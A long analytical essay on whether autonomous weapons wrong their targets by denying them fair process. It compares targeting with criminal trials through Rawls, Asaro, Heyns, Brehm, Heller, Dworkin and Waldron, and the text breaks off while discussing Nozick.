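# Does killing by machine need a fair process? Autonomous targeting compared with automated judging

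## What does it mean to say that killing needs a fair decision and not only a correct one?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly against missiles, radars and warships. Since 2013, states have debated whether to ban or restrict them, especially those that would attack people. Much of that debate is about mistakes, such as taking a civilian for a fighter. Supporters of the procedural objection argue instead that a killing can be wrong because of how the decision was made, even if the right person died. Some of them, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, draw on the idea of due process, the fair procedure that a state owes a person before it takes life, liberty or property. This typically includes notice, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons and review. Most people would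 say that a court wrongs a guilty man if it convicts him without a trial, even though the verdict is correct.

A comparison of two killings that differ in only one respect shows what the objection must rest on. In the first, a soldier watching a road sees an armed enemy fighter and fires a missile, which kills the fighter at once and harms nobody else. The second is the same except that a machine fires the missile. An officer activated the machine that morning with a description of enemy fighters, and it has detected a match. If only the second killing is wrong, the reason must be something that happened, or failed to happen, before the missile was fired, because the target's status, his pain and the harm to bystanders are the same in both cases.

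Defenders of autonomous weapons use the same kind of comparison to deny that any difference exists. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow reports their argument that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from an autonomous system, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter, so the robot cannot be the problem. Sparrow replies that a person who launches an autonomous weapon does not launch the missile herself. He argues that the robot is part of her means of killing, and that a means can be wrong even if its physical effect on the victim is the same. This reply keeps the question open, but critics still have to identify what makes this means wrong.

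Lawyers face a similar choice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) describes two ways of reading international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed conflict may be fought. Under the first, the law governs only effects, so armies may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. The second also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. The two killings on the road are legally identical under the first reading but may differ under the second.

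### What the machine selects

A person is involved in the second killing too, and it matters what that person has and has not chosen. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, responds to what its sensors detect, using a generalised targeting profile. The profile is the set of observable features, such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature, that the system treats as marking a legitimate target. The definition covers technology as crude as a landmine, as well as the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service against incoming missiles since 1980. It excludes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot picks the target, and decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets to a human who formally decides.

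Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that selecting a target is hardly ever a single act. Military staffs narrow a pool of candidates in stages, and even with a genuinely autonomous weapon a human has normally chosen the category before the machine finds a member of it. The chair of the expert group that negotiates on these weapons in Geneva drew the line in much the same place in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript, the chair contrasts a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified with a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. Only the class leaves the selecting to the machine. (The line is a working characterisation and binds nobody. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed only to two more years of talks, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more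 talks* (2026).)

So the officer in the second case did decide that fighters of this description, on this road, during these hours, should die. But the officer did not decide that this man would die, and could not have known it.

### Three rules that both killings satisfy

Three duties in the law of war recur throughout the argument.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets, and to spare civilians as well as fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. A pilot may bomb an army truck full of shells but not the commuter bus behind it.
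- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may not bring down an occupied apartment block to kill one lookout on its roof.
- **Precautions** oblige attackers to take feasible care, which includes checking that the target really is a military one. An officer with a drone overhead must use it to see whether troops still occupy a farmhouse before shelling it.

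Distinction and proportionality limit what attackers may hit and how much civilian harm they may cause, while the duty of precautions governs how they carry out the attack. As Sari notes, attackers must also check the target before weighing the civilian harm, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military targets. The law of war therefore already contains something that looks like procedure. It is harder to say whether attackers owe any of it to the fighter they are targeting, or only to the civilians around him.

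### Is targeting like a trial, a cake or a lottery?

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) sorted procedures by whether the right result has a standard independent of the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to meet that standard.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, one person should cut the cake and take the last piece. That person will cut equal pieces because they want as much as possible. The standard for a fair division is set before the procedure begins, and the procedure guarantees a result that meets it.

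A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, since the court should convict the accused if and only if he committed the offence. But nobody can write rules of evidence that guarantee that result. Even an honest and careful court will sometimes convict an innocent person, and Rawls calls that a miscarriage of justice even though no one is at fault.

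In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a just outcome independent of the procedure. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, and a fair lottery works the same way. Nobody has a claim to the prize before the draw, and the winner's claim rests entirely on it. The draw must actually take place, so an organiser who skips it and gives the prize to someone who could have won has not run a fair lottery.

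Targeting looks most like a criminal trial. Whether the man on the road is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and no soldier or sensor gets such facts right every time. A civilian killed despite careful checks is like an innocent person convicted after a fair trial. Nobody would call that death correct because the checks were good, though we do call a lottery result fair because the draw was fair.

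The fit is not exact. Judging civilian harm "excessive" means comparing lives with military advantage, and conscientious officers can disagree in close cases that perhaps no fact would settle. The law also leaves some choices open. If ten fighters cross the road, all equally far from any civilian, and the soldier has one missile, distinction and proportionality do not determine which of them dies. In these few cases there is no independently right answer, and something closer to the lottery may apply.

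Morss rejects Rawls's view of trials and argues that pure procedural justice better captures what people want from a criminal justice system, so that good procedure is what makes good criminal law. This position would damage the comparison that critics of autonomous weapons draw with courts, even though it puts procedure first. If following the rules is what makes a verdict right, then courts have a power that armies lack, since no amount of proper procedure turns a civilian into a lawful target. Critics who want to keep the comparison do better to accept Rawls's view, in which courts and armies both aim at a truth that they can miss.

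If procedure matters only as a way of reaching the right target, though, greater accuracy weakens the objection. Suppose a machine never attacked anyone it was not permitted to attack. Its targeting would then be like dividing the cake, where the procedure guarantees the right result, rather than like the trial, where the procedure can fail. The fighter on the road would have nothing left to complain of.

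The answer then depends on what procedures are good for. A procedure has instrumental value when it makes correct results more likely, and non-instrumental value when it is worth having for any other reason. Cross-examination plausibly has both, because it exposes liars and lets the accused confront the people whose word may send him to prison. To separate the two kinds of value, we can imagine removing the procedure without changing accuracy and ask whether anything is lost. Rawls allows for such a loss when he writes that trial rules should serve the truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law", although his three classes of procedural justice do not specify those ends. Many courts exclude a confession that the police beat out of a suspect even when other evidence confirms it, which suggests that the law does have ends besides truth.

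The non-instrumental category is wide, however. A public trial may calm a feud or reassure the neighbours, and those benefits have nothing to do with accuracy, but it is not obvious that anyone owes them *to the accused*. The procedural objection claims that the person who dies is wronged, so it needs more than such benefits to support it.

### Three other objections

People who dislike autonomous weapons often hold several objections at once, and an argument for one can pass as an argument for another.

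The most familiar objection to autonomous weapons is that machines make mistakes. Sparrow notes that a sensor has to tell an assault rifle from a folded umbrella, and a gravely wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that machines may come to make such judgements better than frightened soldiers do, and Sparrow grants that reliable identification is much more plausible in settings with few civilians, such as anti-submarine warfare. Better sensors and software weaken this objection but not the procedural one, which a critic could still raise against a machine that never made a mistake.

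Another worry is that no one will be responsible when a machine kills, which is a separate problem from whether the decision to kill was fair. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva expert group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft language under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) names the person who chose to use the weapon as an obvious candidate for blame, but concedes that blaming that person may seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. A law making commanders answer for every strike would settle whom to punish afterwards, but it would not change the decision to kill. Similarly, an officer who shoots a prisoner without trial and signs the report is fully responsible, even though the prisoner had no process.

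The objection from dignity is closest to the procedural one. Sparrow observes that soldiers are allowed to kill their enemies in horrible ways but not to mutilate their corpses, because mutilation expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. He argues that sending a robot to kill expresses a similar disrespect, given how most people now understand the act. He admits that relying on shared conventions makes the case weaker than critics might like. Adding steps to the decision would not answer this objection, because it is to the use of a robot at all. A rough test of whether an objection is procedural is whether the critic would withdraw it if a hearing, reasons and an appeal were required before the robot fired.

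### Four things "fair process" can mean

Even with those objections set aside, "fair process" covers at least four separate demands:

1. A human decides. Some writers claim a right to a human decision, that is, a right that certain decisions about a person be made by a human and not by a machine.
2. The decision is about this individual. An individualised decision rests on facts about this person and not only on the group to which the person belongs.
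3. The affected person can answer, by disputing the facts, explaining or giving up, before the decision takes effect.
4. Someone can give reasons for the decision, and someone else can review them.

A decision can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. When an artillery officer shells a trench, a human makes the decision, but the officer knows nothing about any particular soldier there, and none of the soldiers gets to reply. Sparrow makes a similar point about the officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates and will almost never know whom it kills. An ordinary criminal jury in England or the United States is human, judges one individual and hears that person's side, but gives no reasons for its verdict. A machine that recorded every sensor reading and every rule it applied might do better than the jury at giving reasons, even with no human choosing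 the target.

The diplomatic texts cover only part of this list. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the provisions of the Geneva draft that the ICRC considers essential. They include human judgement and control, and a requirement that a weapon's workings be traceable and explainable, which correspond roughly to the demands for a human decision and for reasons. None of the listed provisions gives the person under attack a chance to answer. The ICRC also ties explainability to the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because users who cannot understand a weapon cannot control what it hits. This reason is instrumental, so a government could accept it and still deny that anyone owes reasons to an enemy fighter.

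Each demand therefore needs its own test, first against what law and morality require of human soldiers in combat, and then against the case of a machine with perfect accuracy. Justifying one demand does not justify the others. For example, even if a fighter is entitled to a decision based on facts about him in particular, it does not follow that only a human could make that decision.

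## How does the argument get from due process to a human decision to kill?

Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, separates two questions about machines that kill in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). The first is the empirical question of whether a machine could apply the law of war well enough, and the second is the moral question of whether a machine should make such decisions at all. If critics argue only about the first, their case depends on what programmers can build. Asaro wants a reason that would hold whatever programmers built, and he looks for it in how courts work.

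Laws are general and never complete, so someone has to work out whether a rule fits a particular case. In a trial, judges, lawyers, witnesses and jurors do this together. Asaro thinks that replacing them with a program would destroy due process, and he extends the point to killing. He never sets the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Due process is the right to question the rules and their application to one's own case, and to appeal to informed human understanding.
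2. Applying a law means weighing interpretations that conflict, and computers cannot do this.
3. Human judgement is constitutive of justice. Without it there is no justice, however good the results.
4. So when a state or its agents decide about somebody's human rights, the final decision must be a human being's.
5. Killing overrides the most basic human right.
6. So nobody may give a machine the authority to kill, however well the machine performs.

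Asaro's conclusion covers police officers, border guards and prison guards as well as soldiers, and he suggests that similar arguments might apply to arrest, deportation and eviction. He wants every use of force to involve an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake, and he says that a badly trained person who rapidly confirms a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton.

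Asaro allows that machines might become more accurate than people. If a system could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, he would want armies to use it as an adviser and leave the decision to a person. He presents this as having no drawback, since the same system could advise as easily as it could fire. That is nearly right for civilians if the machine proposes targets and the human can only refuse them. The human can then err only by sparing people, so bystanders are hardly worse off than under the machine alone. But a refusal that is wrong or comes too late can harm the attackers' own side, for example when the fighter on the road reaches a checkpoint. And if the human may also attack people whom the machine has cleared, soldiers can again mistake civilians for fighters. So the ban may do some harm, depending on how the person and the machine divide the work.

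### What computers could not do in 2012

Asaro's best example of interpretation concerns civilians who join in the fighting and so lose their protection from attack. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as joining in only if it is likely to cause a certain level of harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending an irrigation pipe. Another man who shoots at soldiers may be defending his family against an unlawful attack, which does not count as joining in. Asaro stresses that the Red Cross calls these conditions guidelines, because applying them takes someone who understands the situation.

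He wrote that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives, and that it might well be impossible to build one. He contrasted this ability with playing chess, which leaves nothing to interpret and at which a machine had beaten the world champion. The computers he had in mind followed almost entirely fixed instructions.

That was a fair description in 2012, but premise 2 is now out of date as a claim about all computers, because it does not fit the language models of 2026. These learn from enormous amounts of text. A user can give one a case file, ask for the strongest reading of a statute for each side, and have it choose between them and explain why. If the user raises an objection, it can revise its answer. The models still make mistakes, and the reasons they offer may not be what produced the answer. The machine on the road need not contain such a model, since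 it may only match a heat shape to a description.

The claim that machines perform badly could not have supported Asaro's conclusion even when it was true, because he concludes that no machine should have this authority *however well it performs*. Only premise 3 can support that conclusion. Asaro himself gives it priority, writing that there is no measure of performance at which we should accept an automated system as a replacement for a human.

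Asaro offers little support for premise 3 beyond the statement that a system of justice for humans must rely on human reason. One possible defence is that some acts depend on who performs them. If an assistant writes an apology and sends it without the offender's knowledge, the offender has not apologised, however well it is worded. Perhaps judging is like that, and a flawless machine would sort the guilty from the innocent without judging anybody. This has some appeal for a criminal conviction, through which a community condemns what someone did. It is harder to see why it should apply to the missile on the road, since a missile strike does not express condemnation.

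Asaro's article also makes a more specific argument about proportionality. He says that neither human lives nor military objectives have fixed values, and that attackers partly set those values when they weigh one against the other. If he is right, some of these cases are like the lottery, because there is no independent answer that a machine could get right more often than people do. This is a serious argument, but it covers only attacks that endanger civilians, so it does not apply to the empty road.

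The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had complained that the objection ultimately rests on a moral principle that people simply accept or reject. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, whose rules are addressed to human beings throughout and call for reflection and judgement. The treaties' drafters certainly had human soldiers in mind, but they had no alternative to consider, so their assumption that soldiers would be human does not amount to a requirement.

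### A soldier gives no hearing either

Premise 1 has a different problem, which would remain even if every claim about computers were true. In the killing on the road where a soldier fires, the fighter does not know that anyone is deciding whether to kill him. He cannot dispute the facts, question the rule that lets his enemies kill him while he is just walking, or appeal. If due process is what Asaro says it is, the soldier denies it to him as completely as the machine does. Premise 1 therefore rules out both killings or neither, and most critics of autonomous weapons accept the killing by the soldier.

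The right in premise 1 is a right to question and appeal, but the conclusion is about what kind of thing must make the decision. To connect them, Asaro needs human judgement to be a procedural good in itself, one that an attacker owes the target even when the target takes no part in it and never learns that it happened.

A good reply on his behalf is that emergencies and secrecy can strip a procedure down without abolishing it. When the police ask a judge for a warrant to search a house, the suspect is usually absent and knows nothing about it. The judge is still needed, because she has to think of the objections the suspect cannot make and put them to the police. The soldier may have a similar role, since the fighter cannot question the rule or its application himself. The soldier must ask for him whether he is holding a rifle or a shovel, whether he is trying to give up, and whether an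 order about armed men on this road makes sense for this man. On this view, the soldier's judgement is the one part of a hearing that remains possible in war, and autonomous targeting removes it.

This reply explains why due process belongs in the argument. It also fits Asaro's text, since he describes distinction as partly a duty to consider the lives an attack might take. But on this account, the value lies in what the decider does, which is to raise the objections the absent person would have raised and take them seriously. A judge who signs every warrant unread does none of this, while a machine that generated the likely objections and checked each one might do some of it. To exclude such a machine permanently, Asaro must add that only a human can take an objection seriously, which is premise 3 again and still needs support.

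The reply also has awkward results for ordinary warfare, because a gunner who fires at a map reference does not think of objections on behalf of anyone in particular. Asaro could accept this, since he says that we make allowances for soldiers who decide under extreme pressure but should not turn those allowances into our standard. That position is consistent, but it makes the objection a criticism of much of modern war, with autonomous weapons as the worst case.

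### Is a killing arbitrary if no human decided on it?

The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions who called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013, tried to fill this gap with the right to life. International law forbids "arbitrary" killing. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he argues that human beings have no authority to use force without applying their minds, and that nobody can delegate a power they do not have. On this view, a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary even if the person killed was a lawful target.

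The argument runs into difficulty over what "arbitrary" means in war. Heyns accepts the International Court of Justice's position that the law of war determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. A machine that obeyed the law of war would therefore not kill arbitrarily, unless that law itself required human deliberation. Heyns relies on Asaro for that requirement. Asaro, in turn, concludes that only human control can guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary, so each relies on the other for the point that most needs proof.

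The law also links arbitrariness to due process more directly. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes a 2019 comment by the United Nations Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. The committee counts a lack of due process among the things that can make a killing arbitrary. This would greatly strengthen the critics' case if it applied to the fighter on the road. But Human Rights Watch also says that an arbitrary killing in wartime is one that the law of war forbids, so the same difficulty returns.

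Heyns considers the opposite view, that computers are the surest protection against arbitrariness because they treat like cases alike. He answers that war rarely presents the same situation twice, that machines that learn may behave unpredictably, and that consistency is no virtue in itself, since genocide can be consistent. These answers are reasonable, but they show only that consistency is not enough, not that the missing element is a human decision.

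Heyns's most striking comparison is with mandatory death sentences. Under such a law, the legislature rules in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge may not consider a lesser punishment. Human rights bodies widely regard this as a violation of the right to life. Heyns argues that people who program or activate an autonomous weapon do the same thing, because they decide before they can know the circumstances of any particular death. The comparison is a good one, but it supports a demand for an individualised decision, not necessarily a human one. Humans write mandatory sentencing laws and humans carry them out, yet the condemned person still doesn't get an individualised decision. A human gunner shelling a trench doesn't make one either, while a machine that responded to the relevant differences between people could in principle do so.

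Heyns also imagines a computer whose rulings lawyers could not tell apart from those of human judges. He suggests that we would still refuse to let it dispense justice. Many readers will share this intuition, but it restates premise 3 and is open to dispute even for criminal courts. Heyns notes that war differs from a courtroom because it involves responding to an emergency.

He and Asaro also disagree about how much human deliberation is enough. Asaro wants it in every use of force. Heyns requires it somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily each time the weapon fires. He even allows that control might be sufficient if people wrote the original program and kept a real opportunity to override the machine. The officer who activated the machine that morning fails Asaro's test. With a working override and enough time to use it, the officer might pass Heyns's. (Heyns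 separately values the chance that a soldier may hold fire, which is an argument about mercy more than about who decides.)

### Procedures before and after the shot

Asaro and Heyns say little about hearings, explanations or investigations, but the legal researcher Maya Brehm makes them central. In the "process matters" section of *Defending the Boundary* (2017), she collects procedures that courts and legislators already apply to automated decisions and to killings by the state.

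Some due process rules protect people from being sorted by a computer without any chance to respond. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon struck down the American procedure for contesting a place on the no-fly list. A European Union directive on police data, in effect since 2018, presumes that wholly automated decisions with serious effects on a person are unlawful. If a statute permits such a decision, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, including an explanation or a chance to challenge the result.

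Some procedural duties apply after a death. When state agents kill someone, even during armed conflict, the European Court of Human Rights requires an effective, independent investigation that can establish whether the force was justified. Brehm infers that a weapon that made such an investigation impossible from the outset would violate the right to life. She also draws an analogy with secret surveillance, which people can sometimes challenge in court without proving that anyone spied on them. She suggests that people within range of an autonomous weapon who might match its targeting profile should likewise be able to contest its deployment before it attacks anyone.

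These are recognisable forms of due process, and governments could provide most of them. They do not include a hearing for the fighter in the seconds before the missile arrives, and the European directive does not apply to national security activities. They also give only limited support to Asaro's conclusion. An investigator needs records and an understandable account of why the weapon fired, and Brehm wants people to stay involved so that someone can give that account. If a machine's records were clearer than a frightened soldier's memory, this reason would favour the machine. The European right to human intervention requires a person, but mainly to explain a decision or hear a challenge to it.

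Brehm accepts that the law of war leaves some room for attacking people by category, but she argues for continuous or at least frequent human control over every attack, so that someone can notice when circumstances change and adjust. This precaution is sensible, but it is valuable only as a means to that end, so a machine that detected such changes more reliably would weaken the case for human control.

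Human Rights Watch argues in the opposite direction. It says that judging whether a killing respects human dignity requires examining the process behind it as well as its consequences, and that whoever carries out the process must understand the value of a life and the significance of losing it. In its view, machines cannot understand this, lack compassion, and reduce people to data points. It says this objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

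This gives premise 3 the content that Asaro left out. On this view, human judgement matters because only a human being grasps what killing takes away. But the argument no longer relies on the target's right to question and appeal, or on anything he could say. Hearings and appeals would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, so its objection belongs mainly with the objection from dignity, even though it uses the word "process".

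### Does the machine decide anything?

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller attacks the arguments that condemn autonomous weapons for not being human. He starts with the claim that a machine decides to kill, which he thinks treats the machine as a person. In his view, an autonomous weapon carries out rules that people gave it, such as an instruction to fire if a camera image matches a database with more than 95% probability and otherwise to keep searching. So when it kills, a human has decided to kill. If so, nobody delegates that decision to a machine, and Asaro's ban on delegating it would never apply.

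That is too quick, because Heller also grants that the people who set the rules cannot know every target in advance. Like the officer on the road, they choose a description rather than a particular man. The dispute is then about how specific a human decision has to be, and Heller gives examples that are awkward for his opponents. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range once a helicopter has dropped it. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy move or shoot back. Gunners laying down a barrage fire into an area without aiming at any specific target. Heller says armies have used such weapons and tactics for decades without ethical objection.

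Asaro can answer the barrage example because the gunners are deciding on this particular use of force at the time, even though they may not know whom they will hit. He has more trouble with another of Heller's examples, the CAPTOR mine of the Cold War, which lay in deep water and automatically launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. No one would have decided on that attack at the time, and it could have killed the submarine's crew. Asaro acknowledges mines as forerunners of autonomous weapons, and he suggests that a treaty could debate exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defences. But he would need a reason to exempt CAPTOR, and without one he should say that the mine would have wronged the sailors it killed.

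Heller's broader objection is that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does what he intends. He argues that psychological research shows bias, exhaustion and emotion distort real decisions, especially in combat. Soldiers in a firefight have little time to reflect on the meaning of killing, and he quotes a drone pilot who compared killing to squashing an ant. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

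This evidence matters most if the reason for requiring human judgement is that it produces better results. It does not refute premise 3, because a person who judges badly is still judging, but it weakens the reply about the absent suspect and the warrant. If soldiers seldom consider what the target might have said in his own defence, what remains of the hearing is often missing in practice, and the machine removes less than the reply implies.

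Schwarz and Renic (2025), two members of the committee that Asaro helped to found, published a response called *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They deny that any critic's case depends on human goodness. In their view, the law of war was always a law for flawed people, who can follow it in a way that machines cannot. They also distinguish knowing a target's characteristics from understanding what a human target is. A soldier who fires into a tree line may know nothing about the people there, but he understands what it means to kill a person. A machine might classify every one of them correctly without understanding anything. This answers Heller's examples better than insisting that soldiers choose individual victims, because it explains how a barrage could differ from an autonomous attack even though neither takes account of the individual.

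Schwarz and Renic are also right to question some of Heller's technical evidence. One of his figures, an accuracy of 94.78% in recognising objects, came from a company's own material. Another, for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is strong evidence of accuracy on a battlefield. But Schwarz and Renic describe AI as valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, which is no longer true of general-purpose models. Premise 3 does not depend on who is right about accuracy.

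Heller's most difficult challenge is that an objection of this kind would forbid autonomous weapons even if they reduced civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic reply that he assumes such harms and benefits are easy to measure. Their reply casts doubt on whether anyone could know that the weapons saved lives, but it leaves open what to do if they did. Heyns accepts the consequence Heller describes. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even where it would save lives, and he thinks machines with power over life and death belong in the same class.

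The comparison with torture helps only if the two wrongs are similarly serious, and the torture victim's complaint is much easier to state than the fighter's. The fighter would have to complain that nobody who understood what his death meant chose it at the time. He can't complain that the machine denied him a hearing, because a soldier would have denied him one too.

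## What are fair procedures for, besides preventing mistakes?

Whether the fighter on the road has lost anything depends on what a procedure gives the person subjected to it. Criminal courts are a useful comparison because they provide most of the procedure that combat lacks. Suppose Ana, a cashier, takes money from the till. The police suspect her, and a court convicts her after a full trial. Each part of the trial probably made a correct verdict more likely, but it is less clear whether any part benefited Ana, since she was guilty.

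### The parts of a trial

When Ana receives notice, she learns what the charge is and which day it concerns. If she is innocent, she could use this to find the staff rota that shows she was at home. Even if she is guilty, she can hire a lawyer, warn her family and prepare for prison, and she knows that the state is not deciding her future without her knowledge.

A hearing helps prevent mistakes because it brings out facts that only the defendant knows and lets her lawyer test the witnesses. The English judge Robert Megarry warned in 1969 that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought a hearing did more than prevent mistakes. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) recounts that he defined adjudication as a process in which the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments for a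 decision in her favour. In his view, anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication itself. If so, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot adjudicate, however often its verdicts are right. Neither Fuller's definition nor the law prescribes a single form of hearing. The Australian judge James Edelman notes in the Federal Court of Australia's *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?* that some cases require an oral hearing and others may not, and that people can disagree about whether the official who heard the evidence must also decide.

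An impartial decision-maker is less likely to convict the wrong person. In 1852, however, the House of Lords set aside rulings by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it. Nobody supposed that the shares had swayed him, and the Lords then found for the company anyway. The losing side gained only a decision by people with no stake in it. Accuracy can still explain the rule, since banning every judge with a stake in the case also removes those whose bias nobody could detect. But accuracy does not explain why the loser felt he did not have to accept Lord Cottenham's ruling, even though it was correct.

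A judge who has to write down her reasons may find that they don't hold up, and a higher court can check them. Ana also learns from the reasons which rule she broke and which evidence counted against her. By giving them to her, the judge treats her as someone who can follow an argument. Other cashiers learn from them too, though this doesn't benefit Ana.

Appeals correct errors and keep courts consistent with one another. They also let the loser, on her own initiative, require officials to answer her. Of the five parts, appeal seems the easiest to do without. The United States Supreme Court held in 1894 that due process does not require states to offer appeals in criminal cases.

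It is easy to say how each part of a fair procedure contributes to accuracy. The other benefits are vaguer, and most rest on some idea of respect or standing, which several theorists have tried to make precise.

### Respect for the person on trial

Robert Summers, a legal philosopher at Cornell, complained in a 1974 essay that lawyers judged procedures almost entirely by their results. He distinguished a procedure's "good result efficacy" from what he called process values, which people achieve during the procedure itself, whatever its result. These include participation, peacefulness, humaneness, privacy, consent, rationality and timeliness. Trial by battle, for example, would be a bloody way to settle a boundary dispute even if God made sure that the party in the right always won.

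Summers showed that people already judge procedures by more than their results, but the values he lists are of very different kinds. Peacefulness benefits the whole neighbourhood, while privacy mainly benefits the person under investigation. Machines seem well able to achieve some of these values, such as rationality and timeliness. Others, such as consent, are missing from combat whether a human or a machine does the shooting.

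In 1976 the US Supreme Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability payments without first giving him an oral hearing. The test it adopted weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied how American agencies decide disability claims, objected that this test leaves out how the procedure treats the claimant. In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), he defended a theory based on dignity, under which officials should treat people as equals, give them some part in the decision, respect their privacy, and act on grounds they can understand. Under this theory, a claimant who gets an unexplained refusal has a complaint even if the refusal was right.

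Mashaw knew that "dignity" is a vague word, and much of his work tries to specify what it requires. Machines may meet some of these requirements better than others. A program that applied published criteria and showed the steps behind each decision might be easier to understand than an overworked official. Whether a program can allow participation is harder to judge, because it depends on whether telling one's story to a program counts as taking part.

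Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, gives the fullest account of why participation matters. He thinks that what ordinary people mean by the rule of law includes a chance to argue one's case before an impartial tribunal. In his view, philosophers miss this when they describe the rule of law, as they often do, as a set of demands that rules be general, public, clear and stable. He holds that procedure matters to the rule of law at least as much as substance does, according to *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a Law & Liberty review of his collected essays. He argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid dog or a crumbling house, because the person has her own view of the rule and how it fits her situation. Chen and colleagues quote his conclusion that law governs people in a way that "treats them with respect, as though they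 had a view or perspective".

This account applies to Ana as well as to an innocent cashier. Ana may think that the till money was unpaid wages, or that the law of theft is too harsh on people in her position. Even if she is wrong on both points and the court would convict her with or without a hearing, Waldron can still say that convicting her without hearing her would treat her like the crumbling house.

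The London Review of Books reviewer of *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* agrees with Waldron that procedure is important but is less sure about its link with human dignity. One could also value hearings for a more practical reason, which is that officials who must justify themselves in public find it harder to jail their enemies. Hearings would then be a check on power even when they don't change the outcome. But the benefit would go to everyone who lives under those officials, and Ana would have no special claim to it.

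### Dworkin and Nozick on the risk of a mistake

Two other well-known accounts also give people procedural rights, but they start from the danger of a wrong result. In *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, an essay reprinted in *A Matter of Principle* (Dworkin 1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that juries of twenty-five would be slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, and much more expensive. He asks whether, if innocent people have a right not to be convicted, a government that keeps the smaller jury violates it. If it does, the state would have to improve its trials before it spent anything on better roads, but if it doesn't, the state seems free to make trials as cheap and careless as it likes.

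Dworkin describes a "cost-efficient society" whose officials may never prosecute someone they know to be innocent, whatever the benefit. But they choose their rules of evidence by weighing the total suffering of people convicted by mistake against the money saved. Dworkin thinks these two practices are inconsistent. An absolute ban on knowingly prosecuting the innocent makes sense only if unjust punishment does a special harm, beyond the pain and lost liberty that any punishment brings. He calls the pain and lost liberty *bare harm* and the special harm *moral harm*. When a community executes a feeble old man for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small, because he had little time left, but the moral harm is very great. Moral harm does not depend on what anyone feels or knows, so a calculation of suffering and satisfaction leaves it out.

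Dworkin still has to explain why a mistaken conviction is less bad than a deliberate one, since otherwise no saving could justify the smaller jury. He relies on two principles of fair play. The first is that a political decision may not deliberately expose some citizens to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. The second is that once the state has adopted a rule that was fair to everyone, enforcing it against a particular defendant is not a new decision that must pass the same test. Framing someone cannot be fair in this way, but a rule of evidence can be if all citizens are equally likely to face a false charge and to gain from the savings. Dworkin concludes that defendants have a right to procedures that give proper and consistent weight to moral harm, but not to the most accurate procedures money could buy.

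Dworkin's argument is a good one against treating accuracy as one more item in a budget. It would help a villager living beside the road whom a weapon might mistake for a fighter. She bears the risk of a careless strike and gets none of what the attacking army saves by checking less, so nobody could tell her that the rule was fair to her when the army adopted it. But moral harm, as Dworkin describes it, comes from punishing people who do not deserve it, and Ana deserved her conviction. His argument therefore gives her no complaint about a correct result, even though it makes accuracy matter more.

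Robert Nozick makes a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines people who live without a state and enforce their own rights. One of them comes to punish a neighbour after deciding his guilt by a method that the neighbour has no reason to trust. Nozick thinks the neighbour may resist, because people are entitled to evidence that the system about to judge them is reliable and fair, and may defend themselves until they get it.

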